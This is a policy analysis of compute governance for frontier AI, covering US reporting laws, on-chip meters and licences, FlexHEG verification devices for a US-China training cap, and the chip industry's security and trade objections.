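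A month-long training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 H100s would draw about 110 megawatts, at the power use Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's chips. A company could not hide a new site of that size, but it could easily hide the run at a large existing site, since 110 megawatts is only about 13% of the capacity of the Stargate site in Abilene. Electricity use would not reveal the run if the data centre had been just as busy the month before.

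If a developer uses a cloud company's chips, that company might notice unreported work. But Google, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about 52% of the five leading developers' capacity at the end of 2025, and to the extent that they run their own chips, no outside provider sees their work. Ansari identifies hardware outside the cloud as a main gap in domestic regulation. The simplest remedy is to put the reporting duty on whoever has a large cluster, but the regulator would then rely on the developer again.

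A developer that rents computing power could divide its work among several providers so that none sees a reportable run. Ansari describes a RAND example in which training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. The providers would have to share information to detect this. Automatic classifiers may not help much against deliberate disguise. They have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to fool them.

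Inspection may also be too slow. Federal inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant, except in industries that courts treat as closely regulated. If OpenAI had used all its late-2025 research capacity, half of its total, for a single job, it could have completed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just over three days. An annual audit would reveal such a run months later, and even a 72-hour reporting deadline would pass only shortly before the run ended.

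The penalties are small too. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day, so New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about ten minutes of that spending. A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would go much further, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, as James reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill followed an unprecedented cyber incident involving an OpenAI model, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Even $20 million a day is only about 15% of OpenAI's spending on computing, although executives who defied a shutdown order would risk more than fines.

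A tamper-resistant meter on every chip would help with some of these problems. It could produce signed totals that a developer couldn't easily falsify, and a regulator could add them up across providers and privately owned sites. To do that, the regulator would also need a register of domestic chips and some way to tell which ones had been used for the same model.

Chip meters would do little to help regulate the internal use of unreleased models. A developer's own staff and its paying customers put similar loads on a chip, and the amount of computing does not indicate whether the model is dangerous. The useful evidence is in evaluation results, logs of what the agents did, and the knowledge of the people who work with them. Regulators could get this evidence by placing inspectors inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power plants. Amodei's commitment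 to give outside evaluators employee-level access is a voluntary version of this. Whistleblowers matter too, because a developer would struggle to hide a frontier training run from the many employees who work on it.

Ansari expects commercial companies to attack a mechanism's firmware or licence-checking logic rather than open up the chips, and thinks existing security features could in principle stop these attacks. But companies would avoid physical tampering because a court could punish them, and that same threat makes ordinary reporting rules work. Chip mechanisms add most when a company is willing to lie to a regulator but not to tamper with thousands of chips. Some companies may be like this, though there is no known case of a frontier developer hiding a training run from a government.

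### Ball's case against domestic chip checks

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues that on-chip governance would be harmful at home, not merely redundant. He made this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which accepts that frontier developers need oversight and that computing is easier to regulate than software.

The United States has used compute controls to deny advanced AI to its adversaries, and Ball thinks it would be senseless to deny computing to the domestic economy. That leaves monitoring as the domestic use for chip mechanisms. A processor on each chip could examine the computations and block malicious uses of a model. Ball acknowledges that this would help developers who release their models openly, because they have no other way to monitor what people do with them.

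This step overlooks that a government could want a domestic limit for reasons other than denial, such as holding back one very large training run until the developer had tested its previous model. Amodei's proposed speed limits are of this kind. Monitoring also doesn't have to involve examining computations, because a meter that signs a count of operations can help enforce a threshold without reading the owner's work.

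Ball then argues that the mechanism would at best be a security vulnerability that the government had forced into all frontier hardware. The precedent is American wiretap law, which requires telephone companies to build police access into their systems. Chinese hackers exploited those systems in an intrusion that came to light in 2024. A similar feature in AI chips would give an attacker the same target in every major American data centre.

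The wiretap precedent applies best to chips that expose the owner's computations to an outsider, as the wiretap systems exposed phone calls. It also applies to remote shutdown, although the danger there is sabotage rather than spying. It applies least to a meter that can only report a total, but every added security component, including a meter, brings its own bugs. Ansari lists a series of attacks that broke the protected areas in Intel's processors, which experienced engineers had designed to be secure.

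*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that, at worst, the mechanism would be a back door through which the government could watch all AI computing on those chips. This would depend on the design and on who received the data. A regulator that got only a monthly total for each company could not read anyone's conversations with a chatbot. But once every chip has a processor that inspects workloads, a later government might need only a firmware update and a change in the law to look at more, and changing the law might be easier than updating the firmware. The warning is therefore reasonable for any mechanism that can inspect content, even if its first use is narrow.

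The last step is that people would move their AI work into an underground market. Ball notes that they can already run sophisticated models on their own computers, and that researchers have trained modest ones on chips scattered around the world. One of Ball's examples is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) trained in 2024 on about a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

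6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

This is less than a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Distributed training has improved since then, but matching OpenAI in secret would still require hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips and the power to run them.

The underground-market argument is therefore strong against rules on how people use existing models but weak against a rule that covers only the largest training runs. A frontier developer trying to escape such a rule would be more likely to build openly in another country than to go underground. Its chips would then fall under export rules, so a government worried about evasion would need both the domestic rule and export rules.

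Ball does see some use for computing rules at home, such as faster permits for data centres that agree to strict cybersecurity requirements. For frontier AI more broadly, Ball would have the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers, and would protect certified companies from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Because this approach regulates companies rather than individual models, it could cover unreleased models as well as public ones. But certification would be voluntary, so a company that most needed supervision could decline and accept the legal risk. If it had no customers for its most dangerous model, that model would not expose it to lawsuits over customers' misuse.

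Supporters of compute governance share some of these concerns. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues say that remote enforcement through hardware is suitable only for extreme risks. By Ansari's account, they call it "highly speculative" and "unproven", and warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse even a chip registry. Limiting remote enforcement to extreme risks would rule out using an off-switch over a late report or an incomplete safety framework. It might allow one for a model that its developer could no longer control, but the switch would then have to work the first time, and nobody has tested the technology at that scale.

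### Licences to operate a chip

A continuous licence would require a chip to get fresh permission at intervals. It is the proposal most likely to constrain American developers, because it could be a condition of running any chip used for frontier models, rather than of exporting one. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would count down an allowance and disable a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance ran out. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger to resist attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage.

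A rule limited to "chips used for frontier models" would be hard to apply because the same chips also do other work. Either every advanced chip has to carry the mechanism, including those in universities and hospitals, or the regulator has to know which clusters developers are using. The second option is cheaper, but it depends on the reporting laws that the hardware was supposed to improve on.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, has gone further with this idea than any other member of Congress. His original plan was about exports. In early May 2025 he told Reuters that a forthcoming bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting unless they were licensed under export controls. An American company running chips in Texas could not have violated those rules. When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act later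 that month, it called for studying the boot restriction rather than requiring it.

After that bill's introduction, Foster described a broader aim in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers. Each chip would check a trusted internal clock at startup and refuse to boot without a current licence, which owners might renew every six months. Several democracies could share control of the signing key, so that, for example, any four of six governments could issue a licence and no president could decide alone. Foster's "endgame" was for international AI safety meetings to negotiate the conditions for getting a licence.

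The talk contains evidence on both sides of whether chips used in the United States would need these licences. Foster said the licences would certainly be necessary in countries with "intermediate levels of trust", such as Malaysia, but that you could "kind of trust" Google in the United States to keep things under control. Foster also said that chips "that will be exported" must not have a debugging mode that bypasses the startup check, and did not set the same requirement for chips that stay at home.

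But Foster also expected owners of large arrays of chips to have to report what they were doing with them, and saw the licence as a way to enforce that duty. In Foster's example, if Elon Musk decided to stop reporting, the government could raise the matter when the licence next came up for renewal. Musk's largest known cluster is in Memphis, so the example makes little sense unless licences apply to at least some chips in the United States.

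Foster's latest plan does not settle whether chip-based rules would bind developers at home. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that a stricter bill would follow in 2027, under which operators of advanced GPUs would need licences that a system verified before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A licence to operate a chip sounds broader than a licence to export one, and Foster apparently did not limit it to chips abroad. But the interview was about smuggling. Another summary of it, Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), reports that Foster predicted political pressure on companies to do a good job of "geographic validation of where the chip actually is", which is an anti-smuggling goal.

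Most likely, Foster wants licensing to cover American developers eventually but has not committed to it for the 2027 bill. Foster could start with exported chips, where support in Congress is strongest, and extend the requirement to domestic ones later. In the talk, Foster said getting agreement to detect smuggling had been like "pushing on an open door". Nothing suggests that getting agreement to license Google's or Musk's domestic clusters would be as easy.

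Licensing would have one advantage over state reporting laws. When a company stops reporting under those laws, the government has to find out, go to court and win. Licensed chips would stop working unless the government renewed the licence, so the developer would have to provide the evidence. But a slow, hostile or understaffed regulator could also halt a company's work by not renewing its licence.

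A six-month licence would also be a slow remedy, because a developer that stopped reporting the day after a renewal could keep its chips running for nearly six months. In that time, a developer with OpenAI's late-2025 research capacity could complete more than 50 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. Weekly licences would shorten the gap but make every failure of the licensing system more dangerous for hospitals, banks and others whose services depend on the same chips.

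Foster's method for checking location could be more useful to a domestic regulator than the licence. It would put a trusted device, perhaps a locked-down iPhone, on the data centre's internal network to contact each chip in turn. A chip that responded within 10 microseconds would have to be within about a mile of the device. That is precise enough to count the chips at one site, unlike ordinary delay-based checks from a distant server. A regulator could use the count to check how large a developer says its cluster is, although an inspector with access to the building could do much the same.

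For now, ordinary law can also take effect sooner than chip mechanisms. The Illinois audits are due to begin in 2028 and do not depend on which chips developers use. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If work began when a bill passed in 2027, strong hardware licensing would not be widespread until the early or middle 2030s. Foster's version might arrive sooner because it would use clocks and security components already in Nvidia's modules, but it would also be easier to defeat. Ansari advises governments to fund the research first and not to write laws that assume the technology exists.

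## Whether an international agreement would bring American clusters under the same checks

If the United States and China agreed to limit how their developers train AI, the laws that make chip mechanisms mostly redundant inside the United States would do little to reassure China. Chinese officials would have only an American regulator's word that OpenAI had kept to the limit, and American officials would have the same problem with DeepSeek, so each side would want evidence it could check for itself.

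Each side would also want the agreement to cover the other's developers, because a government that restrained only its own companies would fall behind. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Such an agreement is the most plausible way for chip-based checks to reach American frontier clusters.

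Some agreements bind their members unequally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. A group of countries led by the United States could copy that arrangement by selling chips to outsiders only if they accept checks, while exempting its own clusters. China makes its own AI chips, so it would have little reason to join on those terms.

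### How a FlexHEG works

The most detailed hardware proposal for such an agreement is the FlexHEG. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, subtitled *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain what it would take for rival states to trust one. The device would work as follows:

1. **Observation.** A second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip and monitors its data. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.
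2. **Evidence.** The guarantee processor compares this activity with an agreed rule and signs a statement about the result. The owner knows what each statement covers and can decline to provide it.
3. **Protection.** A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the hardware. If someone tries to open it, the device disables itself.
4. **Updates.** The device accepts new firmware or rules only if the parties named in the agreement have signed them.

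The design has to be open to both sides, because either could hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An international review could check an existing design for such flaws, but a very suspicious government might accept only a device it had helped design from the start.

If the two sides could not work together even on that, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A Chinese backdoor would then be useless without a matching American one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, which they think would be tolerable compared with the price of an AI chip. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps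 one country's enclosure inside the other's.

Factories are another place to cheat. Aarne and Petrie would have testers examine about one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker compromises *n* devices and the testers sample a fraction *p*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At that sampling rate, testers would have a 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000 compromised devices, a 63% chance with 1,000, and only a 1% chance with ten. Sampling therefore protects well against secret frontier training, which needs many thousands of chips, but poorly against the theft of a finished model, which may take only one compromised device.

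### A cap on training in two countries

Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer may use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model. A million H100s could perform that many in about a month. Suppose also that OpenAI trains in Abilene on Nvidia chips, a Chinese developer trains in Inner Mongolia on Huawei chips, and every chip at both sites has a FlexHEG.

1. **Declaration.** Each government lists its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors from the other country count the chips and look for signs of tampering.
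2. **Recording.** As each developer trains, the guarantee processors count operations and note which chips are exchanging data, so that they can attribute the work of many chips to one run. They also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model at the start and end of each job. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the cap, save the model and present further training as a new run.
3. **Proof.** The devices combine their records into a signed statement that no run exceeded 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The statement does not have to give the actual total, and it contains none of the model's parameters, code or training data.
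4. **Checking.** China checks the signatures from Abilene against keys that it registered when the devices were made, and the United States does the same for Inner Mongolia.
5. **The remainder.** Some chips will be broken, in transit or without a working device. Each government has to show that these chips could not have completed a forbidden run.

The last step would be harder for the United States, because it has more chips. If a country has *N* H100 equivalents, each performing *r* operations per second, then over *T* seconds the largest share of chip time it can leave unexplained is

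u = 10<sup>27</sup> / (N × r × T)

The table uses 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip, and rough capacities of 2 million H100 equivalents for China and seven times as many for the United States.

| Country | Assumed capacity | Unexplained share allowed over 90 days | Unexplained share allowed over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 million | 16% | 4% |
| United States | 14 million | 2.3% | 0.6% |

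These limits are pessimistic because they assume a cheat could combine all the unexplained chips into one run, but under them the same cap would require the United States to account for more than 99% of its chip time and China for about 96%. A treaty with identical terms for both countries would therefore put American data centres under closer scrutiny than Chinese ones.

### If only exported chips carried the device

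If the United States put FlexHEGs only on the chips it exports, the chips in Abilene would produce no signed statements, so China would learn nothing about OpenAI. The United States would learn nothing about the Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia either, because they are not American exports. The only evidence would come from places such as Malaysia and Norway, and from whatever American chips China has bought lawfully. China would be accepting checks on its imports and getting nothing in return.

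Aarne and Petrie see a use for devices on exported chips. The devices could show that a buyer had not resold the chips or broken the conditions of its export licence, but this use doesn't require the United States to prove anything about itself.

A wider option is to install the devices in all data centres, including American ones, that train the most powerful models. OpenAI could then prove how much computing it had used for a model and which safety tests it had run. Outsiders could match every model on the market to a verified training run. But they could not rule out a secret run in a data centre without the devices, and Aarne and Petrie warn that governments might keep racing there.

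They suggest that governments may accept this gap because companies are unlikely to spend huge sums on a model they can never release. That assumption looks weaker now than it did in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly have models far stronger than their public ones, and a developer can use such a model to speed up its own research without selling access to it. Closing the gap would mean putting the device on every new data-centre AI chip, in the United States as well as abroad.

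### Older chips and the timetable

Even that would not cover the chips that companies already own. If every new chip carried a FlexHEG from a certain date and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, older chips would make up 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. If capacity only doubled each year, they would make up 50% and 25%.

The older chips remain even as their share falls. The world had around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, and 1% of them working together could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about five months.

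Aarne and Petrie would therefore begin with a census based on chipmakers' sales records. Owners would register their older chips, inspectors would make random visits to check that nobody was gathering them into a large cluster, and manufacturers would recall some of the chips to add the device. The census looks achievable because a few large companies own most of the world's capacity. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips, which are powerful but hard to collect in large numbers unnoticed.

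Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Their estimate starts when the work is funded, and it leaves out the time two suspicious governments would need to approve the design and factories would need to produce millions of devices. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version could expand "relatively quickly", with much stronger assurance coming later. Ansari's figures for on-chip mechanisms in general imply up to eight years for development and wide deployment. An agreement reached in 2027 would therefore have to rely on other checks at first.

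### Who could change the rules

The answer depends on whether the devices only report what chips do or also block forbidden work.

If the chips only report, a developer can still run anything. The governments negotiate the rules, and the penalty for breaking them or withholding proof is whatever the other side does in response, such as abandoning the cap. China would gain no technical power over a chip in Texas. OpenAI would have to prove its compliance only because the US government had signed the agreement and required it to.

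If the devices block forbidden work, the rules are in the firmware, and all or most of the participating states must sign any change to them. The US government could not lift the cap on American chips by itself. This would bind American developers more tightly than anything now before Congress, and it would give China a say, and possibly a veto, over the software in American data centres.

Under blocking, one country might secretly find a flaw, free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign any change that would free everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make blocking unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because a country that caught another cheating could respond at once.

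They also tested whether either side would gain by leaving. A simplified version of their reasoning sets the value of today's balance of power at 1, and counts both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the chance of winning for the country that leaves first, and *c* the chance that the renewed race ends in catastrophe. Staying in is then the better choice if

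p × W × (1 − c) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance and the first to leave has a 75% chance of winning, a government should stay in the agreement as long as it puts the risk of catastrophe above 11%. Aarne and Petrie's fuller calculation gives a similar threshold of about 10%. But the threshold is very sensitive to the value of winning, *W*. It rises to 33% if a government thinks winning is worth twice as much as the present balance, and to 56% at three times as much. Leaders who expect AI to bring lasting dominance might well value winning that highly.

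An agreement could also use operating licences like those Foster has proposed. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a chip run if any one of several major states licenses it, so it would shut down only if all of them refused. Under Foster's four-of-six version, three governments could block a licence. Aarne and Petrie's version would be easier for the United States to accept because it could always license its own chips, but for the same reason the agreement could not use these licences to enforce a cap against the United States.

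To guard against abuse, the devices might also allow any computation on a small, poorly connected cluster and permanently allow approved uses of models known to be safe.

### Checks that do not need a new chip

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Others would need major investment in verification infrastructure. The finding is more credible because the report makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, by controlling the movement of chips or changing their design.

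Scher and Thiergart compare a range of methods. They assume the cheater is a well-resourced government, which is a much harder opponent than a company avoiding a domestic reporting rule.

| Method | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and security cameras | Declared chips are still in their data centre | Foreign inspectors need physical access |
| Repeating part of a declared job | The developer's record of its computing is accurate | Both countries must trust the data centre that repeats it |
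| Limits on links between groups of chips | Those chips cannot take part efficiently in a large training run | Inspectors must keep checking the connections |
| Classifying work from power use and similar data | A site is probably not training a large model | A state could disguise the work |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Many kinds of claim, including about chip production | Witnesses must be able to speak safely |

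Inspections could start immediately and would not require anyone to alter a chip, but they would mean letting Chinese inspectors into clusters in Texas and American inspectors into clusters in Inner Mongolia. Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Inspections would also compromise secrecy, since an inspector who walks through a cluster learns something about how its owner built it.

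They consider the limit on links especially promising. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but have a very slow connection to everything else. If such a group produces a million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, it needs to send out only 4 megabytes a second. A full training update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, which would take nearly six days to send at that speed. The group could therefore serve customers but would be almost useless for training a large model with other groups. Developers can compress their updates or send them less often, so the limit would have to leave a wide margin.

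It would also miss some of the work that now makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. A group limited to producing text could still generate those attempts for a training cluster elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover this later stage of training as well as the initial run.

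These methods apply to both countries as easily as FlexHEGs do. An early agreement might therefore combine inspections and link limits on both sides, then add FlexHEGs when they were ready. American clusters would come under international checks, but at first those checks would operate outside the chips.

### Whether either government would agree

China has already objected to one-sided checks. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chips it sold there. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

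The summons is good evidence that China will resist tracking that Washington designs and applies only to exports. It is weaker evidence that China would resist a reciprocal scheme, in which Chinese engineers would examine the design and chips in American clusters would carry it too. It still suggests that Beijing would take the possibility of a hidden shutdown function seriously, so a device that only reported would probably be easier to negotiate than one that could block the chip's use.

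The Trump administration is unlikely to make American AI companies report to Beijing, because it will not make them report to Washington. Since January 2025, President Trump has revoked the federal reporting rule for large training runs, and the current text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

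The United States also has more to lose from a cap. Aarne and Petrie point out that when measures keep two countries level, the country that is ahead loses more. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States could avoid this problem for a while if export controls and strong security kept frontier development inside the country. The federal government could then control that development through domestic regulation, without China's agreement.

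The United States has accepted foreign checks before, when the danger seemed great enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a privately run rocket-motor plant in Utah, while Americans did the same at a Soviet factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private American chemical plants. Congress passed a law to implement the convention in 1998, and BIS handles the industrial inspections. A treaty on AI would probably need a similar law before it could bind a developer in Texas. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If a president could keep inspectors out of Abilene on that ground, China would surely want the same right.

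The US and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a state visit in September 2026, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would rely on each country choosing to report, so it would not verify anything. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Their request shows that some of the people these checks would affect want them, though it does not commit their employers.

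### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI has gone further than its staff's letter in one respect, by suggesting what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

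Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. It therefore contains no plan for verification, whether through chips or by other means.

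Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that developers could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not capture. Ivanov offers some evidence for this last concern in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among openly released reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, even a perfectly enforced perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

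The exchange is about what to limit. Anthropic relies on people for verification and has agreed to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei regards this as the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Neither company appears to have proposed chip-level verification of its own clusters.

Embedded evaluators could work well among American developers, who share a legal system and could all accept the same evaluators, but they would work much less well between the United States and China. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American evaluator's report on Anthropic, and Anthropic would not want a Chinese evaluator to have an employee's access to its models. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China as a later step, and he acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult.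 A FlexHEG would be most useful at that step, because it could prove compliance to China without giving it access to American models.

A small number of the devices could support OpenAI's idea. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if FlexHEGs were scarce, developers could reserve them for testing finished models in a way other countries could verify. Each developer could run its model inside a device, measure the model's perplexity on agreed text, and publish a signed result. This would show that a declared model was within the limit, but would not reveal a stronger model the developer had kept secret.

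In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports government measures to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" and encourage international collaboration, and promises concrete proposals on pacing soon. It has not yet said how it would want governments to carry out checks, but those proposals may, and they could call for anything from company reports to devices on every chip at the Abilene data center.

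## What the chip industry and the AI developers oppose, and why

Chip designers fought the Chip Security Act because its duties fall on the chips they sell abroad, even though it spares American data centres. The big cloud companies and most frontier developers, which own and use the largest American clusters, do not appear to have taken a public position on the bill.

The table gives each group's public position as of early December 2026.

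| Group | Checks on exported chips | Checks on chips in the United States | Main stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Their trade association opposes a mandate, but Nvidia now requires its own software for some foreign customers | Nvidia rejects kill switches in any chip; no known position on location checks at home | Foreign sales |
| Cloud companies | No known position | No known position | They own most of the chips |
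| Frontier developers | Anthropic supports export controls but has not asked for checks on the chips; no known position from the others | No known position | Supply of chips, and competition from China |
| Firms that sell tracking | Support a mandate | No known position | New customers |

Google belongs in three of these rows because it designs chips, rents them out and trains frontier models on them. A domestic rule would therefore affect it in all three roles.

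### Security weaknesses

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's main objection in a post in August 2025. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the post came just after China's internet regulator questioned the company about its H20 chips. Reber was therefore addressing both American politicians who wanted controls in the chips and Chinese officials who suspected the chips already had them.

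Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in shutdown control would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single flaw in the control could put every chip that has it at risk. Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts software like a phone's "find my phone" feature because it is optional and the user controls it.

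Reber writes that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not" have kill switches, and he makes no exception for any country. His examples of where the chips are used include medical scanners and air-traffic radar. This is the closest a chip designer has come to a public position on domestic mechanisms. But it concerns remote shutdown, and Transformer points out that a delay-based location check needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. Nvidia still had some reason to worry in 2025, because the original bill directed the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

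The Center for Cybersecurity Policy extends the security objection to location checks. Designers sell the same chips to the American government, the military and operators of critical infrastructure. An attacker who found a flaw in the check might learn where those chips were, or break in and disable them. Old chips would keep their weaknesses even after Congress updated the law, and security teams already struggle to protect equipment its maker no longer supports.

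The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check would only confirm a chip's approximate region. Chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each GPU's power consumption, which can show when a developer is training. This is a good answer on privacy, at least for commercial sites such as the Abilene data centre, whose location is public. It is a weaker answer to the fear of sabotage, because software that responds to outside messages can contain dangerous bugs even if it is meant to send back very little.

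Both Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls and attached a data field to each one that let the government recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could make tens of thousands of automated attempts to produce a fake field that other Clipper devices would accept, and then hold encrypted calls that the government could not read. The Center inaccurately describes this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door. The episode is better evidence that owners will find ways round a government's mechanism than that strangers will break in through it. Clipper also failed commercially, and the Center notes that only one commercial phone ever included it.

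The security objection would be stronger for American clusters than for exported chips. Most frontier computing is in the United States, so a shutdown feature there would let an attacker disable more of it. A regulator worried about dangerous training would also want to inspect or stop computing work, the functions Nvidia and Dean Ball consider most dangerous.

### Foreign trust and foreign sales

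The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia and AMD, came out against the Chip Security Act in early March 2026. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, said that rushing to legislate unproven features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The association fears that foreign customers will distrust any feature Washington requires and buy from someone else.

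The main evidence for this is Beijing's summons to Nvidia over the H20. A week later, a senior American official confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to help locate chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). But the checks are meant to keep chips out of China, so China's hostility is weak evidence of how a buyer in France or Malaysia would react. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* also raises the possibility that other regions would impose their own tracking rules, which might leave a chip subject to the rules of several governments.

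Customers who dislike the checks have few other suppliers to choose from while Huawei remains so far behind. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology even predict that checks would raise American sales. They told congressional leaders in a letter that more confidence about where chips end up would bring "faster export approvals" and access to new markets, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026, NBC News).

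There is little evidence for either prediction. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds will be a useful test, because it imposes tracking on customers who could in principle buy elsewhere. Nvidia announced it only on 30 November, so it is too early to know whether any will leave. The company evidently thinks the loss of trust is bearable, or at least less damaging than a fight with Congress.

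This objection is much weaker for checks on American clusters. American cloud companies are not going to use Huawei chips in their data centres at home, and a law covering every designer would give them no reason to switch from Nvidia to AMD. A domestic rule might even help with foreign customers, because French buyers have more reason to distrust a check that American companies have exempted themselves from than one that every owner has to accept. They might still object to the US government holding the results.

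### Cost and performance

Neuffer also called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven". The available estimates don't support "costly" for location checks. Avellar and Grunewald's highest figure for the landmark network, $12.5 million a year, would buy 500 H100s at the $25,000 each that Burga assumes. The network might cost less, since the demonstration on H100s used servers in Google's cloud, according to Transformer.

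The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is more concerned about performance. It expects the mechanisms to need extra components, power and processing, and warns that even a slight slowdown adds up across a large cluster. The slowdown from a location check would be tiny. A chip that stopped all other work for one second a day to answer a landmark server would lose about 0.001% of its time.

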